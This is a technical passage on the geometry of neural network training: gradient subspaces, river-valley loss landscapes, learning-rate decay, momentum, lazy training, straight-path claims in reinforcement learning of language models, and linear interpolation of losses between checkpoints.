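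Gur-Ari and colleagues measured how much of the gradient's squared length lies in the dominant subspace. In networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the share started small and soon rose close to 1. After about 100 steps, the subspace itself changed slowly, although individual directions within it sometimes rotated quickly. A small gradient step −ηg lowers the loss by about η‖g‖², so they reasoned that the dominant part of the gradient alone should lower it almost as much. Training might then happen mainly in a space with about ten dimensions.

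That estimate treats the loss as a straight slope over the length of a step, and this is least accurate on the steepest walls. On a quadratic loss, a step in a direction with sharpness λ and slope g changes the loss by

−ηg²(1 − ½ηλ)

In the numerical example above, 99% of the squared gradient norm comes from the component across the valley. The straight-slope estimate of the drop in loss from one step is about 1.5, but the loss drops by only 0.39. At the stability limit, η = 2/λ, a step across the valley doesn't lower the loss at all.

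Noise makes this worse. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) derives the step sizes at which a noisy update within either subspace lowers the expected loss. For a single direction of a quadratic loss with gradient g, curvature λ and noise variance s², the learning rate η must satisfy η < 2g²/(λ(g² + s²)). A learning rate that works well in flat directions can easily be too high in sharp ones.

In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2025) tested the proposal by projecting SGD's updates onto one subspace at a time. The training loss stopped falling when they kept only the dominant part of the updates, but training continued about as well as before when they kept only the bulk part. They call the gradient's alignment with the dominant subspace "spurious", and they observed similar behavior with momentum, with adaptive optimizers and at the edge of stability.

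*Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) confirms both results and adds runs that used only bulk updates from the beginning. On a small subset of CIFAR-10, these runs often matched or beat SGD's accuracy, but many diverged early at higher learning rates. A likely reason is that bulk updates do not bring the weights back down from a wall.

*BSFA* (2025) scaled the dominant and bulk parts of the update separately after 4,000 steps of ordinary SGD. Training speed depended strongly on the size of the bulk part but only slightly on the size of the dominant part.

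So Gur-Ari and colleagues measured the gradient correctly, but their inference about learning was wrong. The direction of a single gradient poorly predicts where the weights will be a thousand steps later. The projection experiments also don't show that learning happens along a single line, because the bulk subspace contains all but about ten of the network's dimensions.

*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) uses "bulk" in a different sense. It examines how small changes to the initial weights affect the final weights, and its bulk consists of the directions in which training leaves such changes almost untouched. Restricting SGD to a few thousand of those directions prevented it from learning. This doesn't contradict Song, Ahn and Yun, whose bulk consists of directions with low sharpness.

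### Why lowering the learning rate reveals progress

Training schedules for language models provide more evidence for the river valley. In a warmup-stable-decay schedule, the learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run and then falls quickly to near zero. The loss stays fairly high during the constant phase and drops sharply during the decay. Wen and colleagues explain the drop as a descent from the valley's walls to its floor.

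The size of the drop follows from a balance between noise and slope. In a direction with sharpness λ, each step multiplies the distance from the floor by 1 − ηλ and adds noise with variance η²σ², where σ² is the variance of the gradient noise. The two effects balance when the mean squared distance is ησ²/(λ(2 − ηλ)). Multiplying by λ/2 gives the average loss above the floor:

ησ² / (2(2 − ηλ))

Well below the stability limit, the excess loss is about ¼ησ² in every wall direction. It doesn't depend on the wall's sharpness because the weights wander further on shallow walls, but the loss rises more slowly there. Lowering the learning rate tenfold therefore removes about nine tenths of the excess loss. Progress along the floor depends on the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far. A run with a low rate throughout would stay closer to the floor but travel less far along it in the same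 number of steps.

Wen and colleagues proved that in a valley with a straight floor and no noise along it, the excess loss is proportional to the learning rate. They also tested the idea by training a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights at a constant learning rate and measuring the loss on the straight line between the checkpoints at 20 and 25 billion tokens (pieces of text). The loss dipped between the two checkpoints, as it would between points on opposite walls of a valley. When they decayed the learning rate over the same 5 billion tokens, the loss fell smoothly along the line. Both results fit a river valley, but a straight trough or a plain bowl would also produce them, so they are not evidence that the floor winds.

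Why would language data produce such a valley? Wen and colleagues suggest that some words are much easier to predict than others. They analyze a toy language in which each city has its own distribution of residents' names. At the solution, the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues for one city's part of the loss is

1 − Σⱼ pⱼ²

where pⱼ is the probability of name j. If one name has a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, the sum is about 0.02. If the two names are equally likely, it is 0.5, or 25 times as much. Uncertain predictions form the steep walls and nearly certain ones the gentle floor. With a high learning rate, the model can keep learning facts while its probabilities for ambiguous words fluctuate, and the decay then settles those probabilities.

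In *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025), Dremov, Hägele and colleagues trained a transformer with 210 million weights for 26,400 steps, then reduced the learning rate to zero in different ways, usually over another 6,600 steps. The model's error on held-out text fell along with the learning rate, as expected if the learning rate controls the height above the valley floor. They also plotted the landscape during the decay and concluded that the plots support the river-valley model. Such plots can show steep and gentle directions, but like pictures of the training path, they show only a small slice of the space.

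### Averaging brings the weights down too

Averaging checkpoints from a single run can have much the same effect as lowering the learning rate. The average of two points at x = 0.1 and x = −0.1 lies on the floor. Averaging n independent deviations divides both their mean square and the excess loss by n. If the deviations are similar from one step to the next, the average has to cover a longer stretch of training.

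A longer stretch also has drawbacks. The average falls further behind the latest weights, because it lies roughly in the middle of the stretch. It also leaves the floor if the floor bends too much along the way, as the average of (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) does in the two-weight network. Averaging works best over a stretch that is long enough to cancel the oscillation but short enough for the floor to be nearly straight.

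Schedule-free optimizers average the weights during training and keep the learning rate constant after warmup. They track a fast-moving set of weights and a running average of its past positions. They compute each gradient at a point between the two, use it to move the fast weights, and return the average as the trained model.

Song, Baek and colleagues tested how close this average stays to the floor in a language model with 124 million weights. From checkpoints throughout training, they ran AdamW briefly with a decaying learning rate, which started so low that the weights could barely move along the floor. This sharply lowered the loss of checkpoints from ordinary AdamW at a constant learning rate, but made almost no difference to those from a well-tuned schedule-free run, which suggests that the schedule-free weights were already near the floor. Schedule-free checkpoints trained with poorly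 chosen momentum settings did improve, so averaging alone doesn't guarantee that the weights stay near the floor.

Averaging also can't replace movement along the floor. Dremov and colleagues ran four separate decays on different data from the same checkpoint and averaged the final weights. The average did better than the individual models, but a single longer run on the combined data did better still.

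### What momentum changes

Lu, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape*, analyze momentum in the same kind of valley. In their version, each step follows a running average of gradients, in which the old average has weight β and the new gradient has weight 1 − β. They prove that momentum multiplies the highest stable learning rate by about

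(1 + β) / (1 − β)

Momentum speeds up SGD along the valley floor mainly by damping the oscillation between the walls, which allows a higher learning rate. If the update uses an exponential moving average of gradients with decay β, the largest stable learning rate on a quadratic loss is (1 + β)/(1 − β) times that of plain gradient descent, or 19 times for β = 0.9. At a fixed learning rate, momentum hardly changes the speed along the floor.

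They illustrate this with a floor that follows a sine wave:

L(x₁, x₂) = 2(x₂ − sin x₁)² − 0.1x₁

On the curve x₂ = sin x₁, the sharpness is 4(1 + cos² x₁), so the stability limit without momentum varies between 0.25 and 0.5. A learning rate of 0.4 exceeds this limit wherever the curve runs diagonally. At that rate, plain gradient descent kept oscillating and made no lasting progress, whereas gradient descent with momentum (β = 0.9) followed the curve.

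The same pattern appeared in a language model with about 20 million weights. At a learning rate of 1, SGD diverged without momentum but trained well with β = 0.9 or 0.95. At a rate of 0.1, the choice between those two values hardly mattered.

Many programs leave out the factor 1 − β, so adding momentum also increases the long-run step size, tenfold for β = 0.9. Differences between paths with and without momentum at the same nominal learning rate may therefore come partly from the larger step size.

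Other optimizers divide their movement differently between the valley's walls and its floor. Muon, which the developers of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4 used, adjusts each matrix of updates so that a few directions don't dominate it. *AMUSE* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a small network, a much smaller share of the update falls in the dominant subspace with Muon than with SGD or AdamW. But the adjustment also amplifies small amounts of noise in the sharp directions, so the weights keep bouncing between the walls. Combining Muon with schedule-free averaging reduced the bouncing. On a language model with 720 million weights, the combination reached Muon's final performance in about a third fewer steps.

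### What a two-dimensional valley leaves out

In a two-dimensional valley, with one coordinate across the floor and one along it, the path can move forward in only one direction. A real network has many nearly flat directions, and the path can turn among them. The central flow depends on this freedom to turn. In the two-dimensional formula, if the sharpness rises along the floor and reaches the stability limit, the oscillation cancels all movement along the floor and training stops. Real networks keep learning at the edge of stability because they can move in directions that don't increase the sharpness.

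The formula also separates steep directions from flat ones more cleanly than real landscapes do. Liu and Hu warn that the two kinds can interact, and that optimizers such as Adam produce noise that differs between directions and depends on earlier steps. Cohen and colleagues point out that the Hessian usually has some negative eigenvalues, so in some directions around the path the loss curves downward, not upward as it would in a valley.

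The theorems give little information about how much the path bends. Wen and colleagues assume a straight floor in their results for SGD. Their results for gradient descent, like those of Lu and colleagues, allow the floor to turn, but only slowly. None of the language-model experiments measured how much the floor turns. Researchers could measure this by decaying the learning rate from many checkpoints of a single run and computing the angles between the successive points where the weights settle.

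## When is the path nearly straight?

A training path is straight only if every step points the same way, so the gradient has to keep its direction while the weights move. Very wide networks come close to this because their weights barely move. Several recent studies also report nearly straight paths for language models trained with reinforcement learning, but a random walk would produce some of the same results.

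### Wide networks and lazy training

While the weights w stay close to their starting values w₀, a first-order Taylor expansion describes the network's output well:

G(w, x) ≈ G(w₀, x) + ∇G(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

The right-hand side is linear in w, but it can be a complicated function of the input x. Training is lazy if the weights stay where this approximation holds.

A wider version of the two-weight network shows why width leads to lazy training. Suppose it has m hidden units, and for an input of 1 its output is

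G = (1/√m)(u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₘvₘ)

The target is again 1, and every weight starts at 1 or −1. The two weights have the same sign in half of the units and opposite signs in the other half, so the output starts at 0. The slope of the output in each weight has magnitude 1/√m, but there are 2m weights, so the output reaches 1 once each has moved by about 1/(2√m). The weight vector moves by about 0.7 at any width, while its starting length is √(2m).

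The derivative of the output with respect to uᵢ is vᵢ/√m, so the gradient hardly changes if the weights hardly change. Under gradient flow, the path turns by exactly ½ arctan(1/√m), which is 18 degrees for two units, 2.9 degrees for 100 and 0.29 degrees for 10,000.

With many training examples, a step on one example also changes the outputs for others. The size of this effect depends on the inner product of their gradients:

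K(x, x′) = ∇G(w₀, x) · ∇G(w₀, x′)

Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced the neural tangent kernel in 2018. With a suitable scaling of the weights, the kernel stays constant throughout training in the limit of infinite width. A network in this limit cannot learn new features, although practical networks appear to learn them. Other scalings allow features to change at any width, so the argument for lazy training fails under them.

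### A linear model can still take a bent path

The wide network above has a single training example, so its linear approximation can move in only one direction. With n examples and squared error, the linear model's errors split into components along the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix. A component with eigenvalue κ shrinks as e^(−2κt/n). If the eigenvalues differ, some components shrink faster than others, and the path bends.

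A quadratic loss in two dimensions is enough to show this:

L(x, y) = ½(10x² + y²)

From (1, 1), gradient flow gives x = e^(−10t) and y = e^(−t), so the path is the curve x = y¹⁰. It starts 6 degrees from the x-axis and arrives at the minimum along the y-axis, a turn of 84 degrees. Its greatest distance from the straight line between its ends is 0.49, or 35% of the line's length. The Hessian is constant here, so the gradient is exactly linear in the weights.

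The path would be straight if the loss were equally sharp in both directions. It is also nearly straight if training stops early. By t = 0.02, x has fallen by 18% and the path has turned about 1 degree. So a short run can look straight even if a longer run on the same loss would bend sharply.

### Reports from reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as math exercises. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each problem, then makes the correct ones more likely and the incorrect ones less likely. Researchers have reported three regularities in how the weights change during this training, two of which concern the shape of the path.

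Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, took the total update that reinforcement learning made to each weight matrix and kept only its largest rank-1 part, which is a single column vector times a single row vector. When they rescaled this part to the size of the full update and added it to the original model, they recovered 99% of the trained model's reasoning performance on average. Updates from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, needed many more components.

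This result describes the structure of an update but doesn't show whether the path to it was straight. Weights can follow a curve to a rank-1 update or a straight line to a full-rank one.

Cai and colleagues also report that the rank-1 part evolves linearly, with a linear fit explaining 91.4% of the variance on average (R² = 0.914). But their regression relates the column vector to the model's accuracy, not to the training step. Each vector has thousands of entries and there are far fewer checkpoints, so even vectors in unrelated random directions would give an R² close to 1. Their forecasts of later vectors from early ones are better evidence, with an average error below 5%.

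In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a straight line to each weight's value over the training steps, leaving out weights that never changed. Across 12 reinforcement learning setups, with models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights, the median R² was between 0.73 and 0.87, and 70% to 82% of the weights had an R² above 0.7. The log-probabilities that the models gave to fixed pieces of text followed straight lines about equally well.

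Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, trained three Qwen models with GRPO for 500 steps and saved a checkpoint at every step. For each tensor (a block of weights, such as one matrix), they found the single direction that best captured its displacements from the start of training. In most tensors, the position along this direction changed almost linearly with the training step (R² above 0.98).

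### How a random walk scores on the same tests

The R² values of 0.98 and 0.8 have very different baselines, so the higher one isn't necessarily stronger evidence. *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* (Nelson and Kang, 1983) found that a random walk with no trend has an average R² of about 0.44 when regressed on time, regardless of its length. About a quarter of such walks score above 0.7. The weights in Wang and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs score well above this baseline, while those in their supervised comparison run roughly match it, with a median R² of 0.43 and 26% above 0.7.

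The main direction has a much higher baseline because it is fitted to the path. In a long random walk of the kind Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein analyzed, the position along the main direction, measured from the start, follows a quarter of a sine wave, sin(πt/2), as t runs from 0 to 1. A straight-line fit of this curve against time has an R² of 0.96.

A random walk with equal steps also gives baselines for Wei and colleagues' other measurements. They estimated the main direction from the first 75 steps of a run with a 1.5-billion-weight model, extended the fitted line, and compared the predicted displacement with the actual one. The table compares their results, and those of Wang and colleagues, with the random walk.

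| Measurement | Study | Reported | Random walk | Straight path, steady speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² of individual weights | Wang and colleagues | medians of 0.73 to 0.87 | 0.44 on average | 1 |
| R² along the main direction | Wei and colleagues | above 0.98 in most tensors | 0.96 | 1 |
| Main direction's share of the variance in the top five (one tensor) | Wei and colleagues | 81% | 84% | 100% |
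| Cosine of predicted and real displacement, step 100 | Wei and colleagues | 0.72 | 0.78 | 1 |
| The same at step 500 | Wei and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Predicted length divided by real length, step 500 | Wei and colleagues | 2.70 | 2.47 | 1 |

Apart from the slightly higher R², these measurements of the main direction are about what a random walk with no drift would give. By step 500, the actual displacement was about 70 degrees away from the direction estimated early in the run. So the run's path through weight space was not close to straight.

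The results for individual weights are better evidence of steady drift, but they don't show that the path is straight either. If a point moves along a quarter circle at constant speed, its direction turns by 90 degrees, yet both coordinates have an R² of 0.96 when the axes follow the initial and final directions. Even a weight that stays constant except for one jump halfway through the run has an R² of 0.75.

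The two studies used different runs, so one set of paths may have been straighter. Their measures also differ, because Wang and colleagues' median gives every changing weight the same influence, while the main direction depends mostly on the weights that move furthest. Applying both tests to the same checkpoints would show which difference matters.

### Does the small distance explain the straight lines?

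Reinforcement learning changes the weights very little. Wang and colleagues mostly used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, at which AdamW can move a weight by only about 0.001 in 1,000 steps. Cai and colleagues found that updates from supervised fine-tuning and distillation (training on another model's answers) were 10 to 100 times larger than those from reinforcement learning. The gradient may not change direction much over the short distance that reinforcement learning moves the weights.

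Wang and colleagues reject this explanation. Among weights that changed by more than 5%, the average R² was still above 0.7. Raising the learning rate tenfold barely changed the median, which was 0.84, but it made training less stable and lowered accuracy on a math competition by roughly 30%. Replacing AdamW with SGD gave 0.81, and starting from a model without prior fine-tuning gave 0.87.

These tests weaken the explanation but don't rule it out. Whether training is lazy depends on how much the network's gradients change, and a few weights can move by 5% without changing the gradients much. No experiment compared supervised and reinforcement learning over the same distance. The supervised run with a median of 0.43 used a different model and dataset, and its learning rate was 1,000 times higher than in most of the reinforcement learning runs.

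Wang and colleagues attribute the straight lines to noisy rewards instead. An answer's reward applies to all of its words, including mistakes in a correct answer and good steps in a wrong one. They argue that only frequent patterns survive this noise, and they keep pushing the weights in the same direction.

Their theorem, however, assumes lazy training. At the starting weights, the average GRPO gradient in their simplified model is

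√(p / (1 − p)) · v

where p is the share of correct answers and v is the average gradient of the log-probability of a correct answer. As p rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the factor in front rises from 0.5 to 2, which changes the speed but not the direction. Away from the starting weights, the theorem's bound on the error grows with the distance moved. So the theorem guarantees a nearly constant direction only while the displacement is small, and it concerns the average gradient, without minibatch noise.

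They also tested noise directly by randomly reversing the sign of the loss on some words during supervised fine-tuning. This raised the median R² from 0.43 to 0.58, still well below the reinforcement learning runs, and more noise lowered it again. Reversing a share q of the signs also multiplies the average gradient by 1 − 2q, so the noisy runs probably made less progress, which can make a path look straighter, as in the quadratic example.

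The set of moving weights also seems to change during a run. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that reinforcement learning changes fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning, but that the number grows as training continues. Some of this growth may come from rounding. The models store their weights in a 16-bit format, in which a weight near 0.02 can change only in jumps of about 0.0001, so a slow, steady drift doesn't show up until it is large enough to round to the next value. The updates of separately trained models also shared no main directions, so even if each path is straight, its direction depends on the run.

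### Extrapolating a run instead of finishing it

If the path were straight, a developer could train for a short time, extend the line, and skip the remaining steps. The formula for linear interpolation between checkpoints at steps t₀ and t₁ also gives the predicted weights at a step t after t₁, with a = (t − t₀) / (t₁ − t₀), which is then greater than 1.

Wei and colleagues' method, RELEX, applies this idea along each tensor's main direction and fits the line to all the early checkpoints. Using the first 75 of 500 steps, it matched full training on the MATH benchmark for the two smaller models, scoring 71.6% against 71.5% and 85.6% against 85.5%. For the largest model, it used the first 100 steps and scored 87.4%, compared with 88.5% for full training.

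Much of the improvement comes early, however. The smallest model started at 48.2%, and its extrapolated version scored 67.8% at step 100. Extending the line from there to step 500 added 3.8 points.

Going further is risky. The table shows MATH accuracy in percent for predictions from the first 50 or 125 steps.

| Model | Before training | After 500 real steps | Steps used | Predicted step 500 | Predicted step 750 | Predicted step 1,000 |
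|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2 | 71.5 | 50 | 70.8 | 70.8 | 66.3 |
| | | | 125 | 70.9 | 71.7 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0 | 85.5 | 50 | 84.1 | 82.5 | 78.3 |
| | | | 125 | 83.7 | 73.8 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9 | 88.5 | 50 | 84.7 | 57.4 | 22.7 |
| | | | 125 | 87.5 | 88.0 | 85.6 |

At step 1,000, two of the six predictions are worse than the untrained starting model. Using more real steps helps the 8-billion-weight model but hurts the 4-billion-weight one, so a developer has to find a suitable number by testing, which reduces the savings.

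Good accuracy also doesn't show that the prediction follows the real path. At step 500, the smallest model's extrapolated weights matched the accuracy of full training, even though they had moved 2.7 times as far and in a very different direction. Cai and colleagues found a possible reason. When they scaled a rank-1 update up from zero, accuracy rose quickly and then leveled off, so a prediction can be far off in distance and still give good accuracy.

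AlphaRL fits the relationship between rank-1 updates and accuracy, then solves for the update that should match the fully trained model. Using only the first 40% of training on Qwen3-8B-Base, it averaged 53.3% on six benchmarks with one training algorithm, compared with 53.4% for full training. It fell about 2 points short with two other algorithms. Using only the first 10%, it fell about 7 to 8 points short with all three.

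Wang and colleagues found that predictions from the first 300 steps were best around step 900 and then got worse. To limit the error, they alternated real training with extrapolation. By repeating a cycle of 20 real steps and 100 extrapolated ones, they reached 38% on the 2024 AIME, a math competition, after 180 real steps instead of 1,100, a 6.1-fold speedup. When they used equal numbers of real and extrapolated steps to reach 40%, the reported speedup was only 1.6-fold.

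Extending a line can also change a model's behavior without making it better overall. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) extended lines past code-writing models trained with stricter or looser checks. In one direction, fewer programs exceeded their time or memory limits but more gave wrong answers, and the share of solved problems stayed almost the same. The models stopped producing usable text when the lines were extended far enough.

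### A sharp turn between training stages

Developers often use supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The switch changes the loss, so the path can turn abruptly even in a linear model.

Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, measured this turn in a model with 1.7 billion weights. They trained it with supervised fine-tuning for a little over a quarter of the steps and with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for the rest, then projected the checkpoints onto two principal components. The largest turn, about 107 degrees, came exactly at the switch to DAPO, so the first movement under reinforcement learning partly reversed the last movement under fine-tuning, at least in this plane.

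The turns at the other 16 checkpoints averaged about 16 degrees, and the total was 369 degrees. The path was 1.22 times as long as the straight line between its ends. With ten components, which held 96% of the variance, the total was still 291 degrees.

Cheng and colleagues compared this run with one that used a single loss throughout and combined given answers with the model's own. The single-loss run's path turned by only 58 degrees in the plane and 71 degrees with ten components. That run also kept reusing old answers, which may have steadied the gradient. When they kept the two stages but replaced DAPO with a version of their own loss that used only fresh answers, the path still turned by 356 degrees in a plane fitted to that comparison, so the choice of DAPO explains little of the turning.

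## What does the loss do on the straight line from the start of training to its end?

The loss usually falls along the straight line from the initial weights to the final ones, or stays flat for most of the way and then falls, even though training does not follow that line. Researchers call this property monotonic linear interpolation. It is not a reliable sign that a neural network is easy to train, though it once looked like one, because the loss also falls along the line when the task is hard, and along lines from random starting points that the run never visited. Lines from checkpoints saved slightly later in training are more informative about the path, because many of them cross a loss barrier that the run went around.

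### A smooth descent in seven models

To find out whether SGD has to escape from a series of local minima, Goodfellow and colleagues evaluated the training loss along the straight line from the start of training to its end. They did this for seven models, including image classifiers, a generative model and a recurrent network for text. On MNIST, the loss fell quickly and then leveled off, and its curve was nearly convex apart from a short flat stretch at the start. For one network, they found no small bumps after checking 200 points along the whole line, 200 more in the first 1% and another 200 in the last 1%.

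They concluded that a coarse line search, which tries a few step sizes in a single direction, could train such a network well if it started in the right direction. In their view, SGD succeeds because "these tasks are relatively easy to optimize". But the right direction here leads to the final weights, and finding those took a full training run.

Some of the models had obstacles. For a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a wide, low barrier lay close to the start of the line, possibly because the initial weights were too large. For the generative model, the line passed through a local minimum with a high loss, which SGD avoided by a wide margin. For a third network, the loss was smooth along the line, but a low, steep ridge separated the line from SGD's path and kept SGD in a narrow canyon. A smooth loss along the line is therefore poor evidence about the loss surface around SGD's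 path.

The choice of models may also have favored a smooth loss along the line. Goodfellow and colleagues picked networks that performed well on benchmarks, and they note that researchers may have tuned these networks until SGD could train them easily.

### Larger networks have a long plateau

In 2020, Frankle repeated the experiment with a small MNIST network and three larger ones: VGG-16 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. He evaluated 100 points per line, using test images instead of training images to save computation.

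The MNIST network again had a nearly convex curve. In VGG-16 and ResNet-20, the loss stayed close to its initial value along most of the line and dropped only near the end. In ResNet-50, it had not dropped at all by the last point measured before the final weights, so all of the drop came in roughly the last 1% of the line. On these plateaus, the networks classified images no better than random guessing. The loss also rose slightly about 60% of the way along the line for ResNet-20 and 99% of the way for ResNet-50.

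A line search would be unlikely to find a solution, even in the right direction, because the loss along most of the line doesn't indicate that there is one ahead.

### Later checkpoints have barriers in front of them

Frankle also measured the loss on straight lines from checkpoints saved during training to the final weights. On MNIST, the loss still fell smoothly along these lines. In the larger networks, barriers appeared very early in training and disappeared later.

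| Network | Steps in the run | Barriers from about step | No barrier after about step | Share of the run by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 62,560 | 16 | 8,000 | 13% |
| ResNet-20 | 62,560 | 16 | 2,000 | 3% |
| ResNet-50 | 112,590 | 256 | 50,000 | 44% |

These barriers are direct evidence that the path goes around regions of high loss. If a run had gone straight from one of these checkpoints to its final weights, its loss would have risen first. But the loss fell during training, so the run must have taken another route.

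Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation*, give a function of two variables on which gradient descent takes such a detour. With 4/3 added so that its lowest value is zero, the function is

L(r, θ) = 4/3 + (1 − ⅓ sin θ)(r⁴ − 2r²)

Here r is the distance from the origin and θ is the angle from the horizontal axis. The landscape has a hill at the origin and a circular valley around it at r = 1. The valley floor slopes down from (0, 1) along both sides of the circle to the minimum at (0, −1).

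From a point on the floor just beside (0, 1), gradient flow follows the circle halfway around, and the loss falls steadily from 0.67 to 0. The straight line between these points goes almost over the top of the hill, where the loss is 1.33. Halfway along the curved path, at (1, 0), the straight line to the minimum still crosses a barrier, with the loss rising from 0.33 to 0.42 before it falls. By three quarters of the way along the path, the barrier is gone.

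The barriers in Frankle's networks disappear in the same way. The loss hardly rose along lines from the initial weights, probably because it was already about as high at the start as in the regions the lines cross.

Barriers also avoid two problems that affect measures of bend. Random jitter cannot create a barrier on a convex loss, however much the path wanders. Rescaling the weights around a ReLU in the same way at every checkpoint changes the angles on the path but not the height of the barrier. This is because each straight line becomes another straight line with the same losses along it.

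A path can bend even when the straight line from its start to its end has no barrier, so barriers do not measure how much a path bends. For example, the two-weight path from (0.5, 0) turns by 41 degrees, but no straight line from a point on it to its end has a barrier.

### How far can the outputs turn before the loss rises?

When the weights move along a straight line, the network's outputs usually follow a curve. *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (Lucas, Bae and colleagues, 2021) shows that the loss must fall along the whole line if this curve does not turn too much.

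Let z(a) be the vector of outputs at position a on the line, and let v(a) be its rate of change, scaled to length 1. The Gauss length of the output curve is

∫₀¹ ‖dv/da‖ da

The Gauss length of the curve that the network's outputs trace is the total angle, in radians, through which their direction of travel turns. It is zero if the outputs move in a straight line. Lucas and colleagues prove that if the loss is the squared error, and the curve is smooth and ends exactly at the target, then a Gauss length below π/2 guarantees that the loss falls all the way along the straight line from the initial weights to the final ones.

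With squared error, the loss is the squared distance from the output to the target. If this distance grows at some point on the line, the output is moving at an angle of more than 90 degrees (π/2) to the direction of the target. To end at the target, its later movements must add up to the remaining displacement. If they were all within 90 degrees of its current direction, their sum would be too, and the output could not reach the target. So the output must later move in a direction more than 90 degrees from its current one.

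On the line from (0.5, 0) to the solution on the opposite branch, the two-weight network's output first falls from 0 to about −0.04, then rises to the target of 1. The loss rises slightly on this line because the initial fall moves the output away from the target.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. An output can spiral into its target, turning many times while getting steadily closer. A real network's loss is also an average over many examples, so it can fall while some outputs move away from their targets. Still, Lucas and colleagues found that networks with a larger average Gauss length tended to have larger rises in loss along the line.

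The theorem also links the smooth descent to lazy training, in which the weights barely move. The outputs then change almost linearly, so their path bends very little. Lucas and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently wide networks, the loss decreases monotonically along the line with high probability.

### Learning rate, Adam and batch normalization

Lucas and colleagues then looked for settings in which the loss rises somewhere on the line. They trained small classifiers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, and kept those that reached a training loss below 0.1. The table shows the percentage of these networks whose loss rose somewhere on the line, for each learning rate. Batch normalization rescales the signals inside a network using their average and spread over a minibatch.

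| Optimizer | Batch normalization | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 83 | 100 |
| SGD | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adam | yes | 17 | 68 | 83 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | – |
| Adam | no | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | – | – | – | – |

Each percentage is based on 4 to 24 networks, and a dash means no network reached the required loss. A high learning rate mattered mostly when combined with batch normalization. Without batch normalization, the loss rose along the line for only eight networks, four with each optimizer.

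For ResNets on CIFAR-10 with batch normalization, the loss rose on 54% of the lines after training with SGD and 77% after training with Adam. These figures fell to 0% and 27% when each block of layers was initialized to pass its input on nearly unchanged.

Lucas and colleagues suggest that the loss is more likely to rise when training moves the weights further. To test whether this explains Adam's higher rates, they combined the direction of one optimizer's steps with the length of the other's. The length of the steps made the difference. Runs with Adam's directions and SGD's step lengths ended less than 20 units from their starting points, and all of their lines were monotone. Runs with SGD's directions and Adam's step lengths ended about 380 units away, and none of their lines were monotone.

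These experiments don't fit well with the table, however. In a related test without batch normalization, switching from SGD to Adam at a learning rate of 0.001 made the loss rise on every line. In the table, the loss didn't rise for any of the 24 networks trained with the same settings. The effect of step length may therefore depend on other details of training.

Tiffany Vlaar and Jonathan Frankle also found exceptions to the link between distance and barriers, in *What can linear interpolation of neural network loss landscapes tell us?* They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at three fixed learning rates. The loss fell steadily along the line at the highest rate (0.1), which moved the weights furthest, and at the lowest (0.001), but not at 0.01. Distance may still matter within one kind of experiment, but it does not reliably predict a barrier.

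### The line does not depend on the run's own starting point

Lucas and colleagues also drew lines to a trained network from 15 random starting points not used in its training. If the loss fell steadily on the line from the network's own starting point, it also fell steadily on these lines. If it rose on the original line, it usually rose on the others. They found this for both a small MNIST classifier and a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10.

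In another test, they randomly reordered the hidden units of either the initial or the final network. This changes the line without changing what either network computes. The loss still decreased monotonically along the new lines.

These results make it hard to treat a smooth loss curve on the straight line as evidence about the path the run took. The curve has much the same shape when the line to the trained network begins at an unrelated starting point. Its shape depends on the trained network and the kind of starting point, but apparently not on the path.

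The kind of starting point does matter. For one ResNet-20, the loss rose along lines from ordinary random starts but fell steadily along lines from the block initialization described above. Vlaar and Frankle found a similar difference with pre-training, in which a network first learns another task. When they trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet and then on CIFAR-10, the loss fell steadily on the line from the pre-trained weights to the final ones, but it plateaued on lines from new random starts.

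They also found that the data can affect the loss along the line. For a small network trained on MNIST, the loss fell monotonically along the line from any random start. Networks with the same design and optimizer, but trained to separate points on intertwined spirals, had barriers higher than the initial loss, and the barriers were even higher on lines from unrelated starts.

### Depth and biases can create plateaus

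The long plateaus in larger networks may result partly from depth. Suppose a network multiplies its input by r weights in a row, all of which go from 0 at the start of the line to 1 at the end. For an input of 1, its output at position a is aʳ. If the target is also 1, the loss is

(1 − aʳ)²

With two weights, the loss falls from 1 to 0.56 by the middle of the line. With ten, it is still 0.998 at the middle and 0.80 at a = 0.8, so about 80% of the drop happens in the last fifth of the line. Each weight is only a fraction a of the way to its final value, and multiplying the weights together compounds the shortfall.

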